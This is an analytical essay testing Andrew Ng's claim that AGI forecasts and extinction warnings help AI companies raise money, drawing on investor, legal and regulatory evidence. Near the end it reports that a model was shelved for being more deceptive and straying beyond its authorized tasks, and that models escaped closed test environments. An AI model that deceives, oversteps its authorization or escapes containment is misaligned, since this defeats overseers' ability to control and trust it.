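Marcus has a much stricter standard. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks to make concrete what it would mean for an AI to match a well-educated adult. They include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The video game is a better test because many people could pass it, and it requires the kind of quick learning in Ng's truck example. In July the Center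 for AI Safety still counted playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that agents couldn't do.

Halperin, who had spent those three hours supervising his playlists, judged Astra by the standard of a well-educated adult. He said, "We just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding."

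## Does AI hype help companies raise money?

Jensen Huang isn't the only person who gains when AI looks powerful. Ng's fundraising claim is about a handful of AI companies, and it has four parts:

1. Companies told stories about AI's enormous power.
2. The stories made those companies look more powerful.
3. Investors gave them more money as a result.
4. The companies told the stories for that purpose.

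Companies certainly told such stories, and some people were probably impressed. There is much less evidence that investors paid more because of the stories, or that the companies intended this. Even if all four of these claims are true, the stories may also be true, just as a flood forecast can be good for insurance companies and still be correct.

AGI forecasts and extinction warnings could affect investors very differently, since the forecasts suggest they could make a fortune and the warnings suggest the product might kill them. Huang makes the forecast and rejects the warning, and both positions suit his business of selling chips. About two weeks after he announced AGI, he put the chance of AI doomsday at 0% and said of AI leaders who warn about it that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Joshua Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

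### How Ng's charge has changed

Ng blamed AI hype on other motives before he said it helps companies raise money. In October 2023 he said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. That December he told a US Senate forum that such companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. His submission, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, also accuses nonprofits of conjuring up "phantoms" to raise money and individuals of seeking speaker fees, but it does not mention investors.

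In October 2024, Ng wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest", on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He made a similar point about looking powerful at the CrewAI summit, and brought up fundraising again in San Francisco. On Bloomberg TV in September 2026, he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he alleged different motives this time, namely publicity and influence over regulation.

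Ng's biggest fight over regulation was about SB 1047, the California bill he mentioned to the students. It would have made developers of very large models liable for some of the harms their models caused, and required a "kill switch". The kill switch requirement is a problem for open-weight models, as The Batch (2024) pointed out, because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone else has modified and is running elsewhere. Ng's letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* began "We won!" after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

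Ng told the students that he had "been in the room" and that some businesses had said untrue things to regulators. He may be right, but SB 1047 is a poor example of large companies using the law against small ones. Roll Call (2024) reported that Google and other large technology companies opposed it. The bill also applied only above a high threshold, such as $100 million in training costs, which would have exempted most startups. Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing open-weight models, and this is probably the better argument against the bill.

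### Do investors pay for AGI forecasts?

At least one large investor has talked about AGI while announcing an investment. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" at a press conference with President Trump to launch Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender quote him at the start of their essay *The Myth of AGI* (2025) and argue that promises of AGI helped motivate the project. Those promises may well have, but Son's remark doesn't settle it, because we can't tell whether he invested because he believed the forecast or was repeating it to support an investment he had already made.

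Hanna and Bender share Ng's suspicion for different reasons. They think "AGI" is too vague to name any real technology and helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. They also say promises of AGI have helped justify limits on regulation, such as a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Ng, by contrast, complains that hype leads to too much regulation, and in 2026 he supported a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

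One way to look for the effect of AGI hype is to examine startups that raised money before they had a product. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion in the spring of 2025 after saying that its first product would be superintelligence. That summer Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also raised about $2 billion without a product, but her pitch was more about AI that people could customize and work with. Investors may have been paying mainly for people who had helped build ChatGPT. Application companies could raise large sums too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, already had fast-growing sales when it raised $900 million in June 2025.

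Research on an earlier boom suggests that words alone can influence investors. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined companies that changed to internet-related names in the late 1990s. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business they did online. Forecasts of AGI might have a similar effect on investors.

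The effect of AGI forecasts on funding is hard to measure because companies usually talk about AGI while also releasing models and signing up customers. For example, Roytburg reported that on the next trading day after Huang's September 2026 post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 15% and SoftBank's rose 2%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were buying the companies most exposed to OpenAI, whose new Astra model had just put it in the lead. Nobody can tell from those prices how much investors cared about the word "AGI".

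Bond markets are a broader test of whether investors believe the forecasts. The economist Basil Halperin co-wrote a 2023 analysis arguing that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by about a point. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have talked about growth of 5%, 10% or more, and Halperin says the world they describe would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021 but are still far below 10%.

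So investors as a whole don't seem to believe the boldest forecasts. Those forecasts could still help a company raise a lot of money, because it needs only a few backers, and they don't have to think AGI is likely. A 1% chance of owning a company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 billion on average, by the 1 percent reasoning that Ng has attributed to AGI startups.

Ng's most concrete explanation of how hype brings in money concerns customers. In his May 2026 letter, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, he says that many software companies charge about $100 to $1,000 per user per year. If an AI company says its product can replace a $100,000 employee, or make one 50% more productive, then even $10,000 starts to look reasonable. This plausibly explains why companies talk about replacing workers. But customers can try the product, and they will presumably keep paying only if it does the work,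 in which case the claim was at least partly true.

### Did OpenAI's deal with Microsoft reward AGI claims?

OpenAI used to have an unusually direct financial interest in AGI. In an August 2026 interview summarized by The AI Wire, Ng said that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had given OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, but that the companies had since removed that incentive.

Under that agreement, OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft until it achieved AGI. Willison (2026) quotes the later terms, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, which has little to do with Ng's jungle driver.

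Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

The old terms gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI had *arrived*, because it could then have kept more of its revenue. They don't show that talk of AGI attracted investors. AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, one of its largest backers, and some of Microsoft's rights, so a forecast that AGI was close should have made the deal less attractive to Microsoft.

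### Do investors pay for extinction warnings?

Company leaders did give such warnings. In 2023 Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In 2026 Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "trading in hype and doom".

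It is much less clear whether this is good marketing. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report about how its pickup trucks might spontaneously burst into flames. The comparison isn't quite fair to Ng, because an AI capable of wiping out humanity could presumably also do a lot of valuable work, whereas a risk of fire doesn't suggest that a truck is useful. But investors also have to think about lawsuits, regulation and public anger. Newport argued in May 2026 that AI companies had started to tone down their warnings of doom, partly because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the summary of *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026), from Deep Questions with Cal Newport. If he is right, the companies themselves thought the warnings would put investors off.

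AI company leaders' warnings about the technology also create legal risk for their companies. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites the leaders' own warnings, Claims Journal reported.

Ng has also cited evidence that the warnings are unpersuasive. In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he cites a large British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI and says the extinction message "largely failed". But the study tested the public, and venture investors may respond differently.

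### Do the people who warn mean it?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, answered Ng on X in October 2023. According to Business Insider, he wrote that one fact didn't fit Ng's "conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

Hinton has since weakened this reply. In July 2025 he called the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth", according to Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025). He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that leaving also let him talk about the risks more freely. He still had no AI company to fund, and he thinks many people in large companies downplay the risks in public. But Ng accused only a handful of companies of using the warnings to raise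 money, and Hinton's sincerity is weak evidence about them.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, was a university professor when he warned the Senate forum in which Ng also took part. In May 2026 he was still warning the companies racing for dominance about extinction, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

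Some of the strongest warnings come from inside the companies and are bad advertising for them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, in a post viewed 150 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Ng saw the warnings that followed as a publicity campaign, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting "found imitation rather than coordination".

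Advocates, rather than AI companies, run most of the organized campaigns about powerful AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where content creators got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks of the White House claimed money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had paid for a global PR campaign about "Godlike" AI. These examples are closer to Ng's 2023 complaint about nonprofits, which raise money from donors, than to his 2025 claim about companies.

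Ng accepts that some of the people who warn about AI are sincere. Yann LeCun, who shares his view of the risk, said in 2023 that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, VentureBeat reported. In his 2024 letter, Ng wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so he usually prefers to argue about substance. That is a good rule, but his fundraising claim breaks it because it is about motives.

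A sincere warning about AI's dangers can also help a company raise money. A founder who believes that AI could kill everyone has a reason to raise billions and build it carefully before somebody careless does.

### Does safety depend only on use?

Ng's suspicion of motives makes more sense if the models themselves aren't dangerous, and he argues that they aren't. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine, an electric car or a smart bomb. The manufacturer can't control how the motor is used, so he says that safety depends on how people apply a technology. In his Senate statement he used the same comparison to argue against rules based on a model's size. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device, so he would regulate the devices, not the motors.

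This is a sensible way to think about many harms. A small model can write disinformation as well as a large one, and the person who spreads it deserves much of the blame. But a motor with faulty insulation may catch fire in a dialysis machine or a blender, however carefully people use it.

AI models have faults of this kind. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. At an August 2026 event where Ng also spoke, Hinton pointed to models that had escaped from closed test environments. He said AIs were "doing things people did not intend them to do" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng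 converge and diverge*).

Ng's own estimate of the extinction risk starts with a fault in the model. In his Senate statement he multiplied three guesses about the next hundred years:

- A top AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

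The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng described the calculation as a hypothetical illustration of the method, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". The method works only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Companies train their models in similar ways, so whatever made one model go rogue might well affect the others. If the chance that the other models failed to stop it were 1 in 2, the answer would be 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher. Ng's other two guesses are just as hard to check.

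### What does Ng gain?

We can apply Ng's filter for hype to his own message that AGI is far off, the dangers are overblown, and everyone should learn to build with AI.

The message suits Ng's businesses. AI Fund's startups look like better investments if frontier models aren't about to replace them. Those startups also benefit from cheap models and the ability to switch suppliers, and open-weight models help with both. Boldstart reported that he said at the CrewAI summit that application builders could access the giant models "inexpensively". Rules that made open-weight models scarcer could raise his companies' costs. His education businesses need students who think AI skills will still matter in ten years. In his Senate statement, he complained that fear of extinction was discouraging students from entering the field.

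But Ng might make more money by saying that AGI was imminent, because excitement about AI helps to sell courses and fund startups, including his own tutoring company. He is also fairly open about his interests and views. The Senate listed him as the managing general partner of AI Fund, and in the 2024 letter he encouraged people to be transparent about their motives and described himself as "strongly pro open source".
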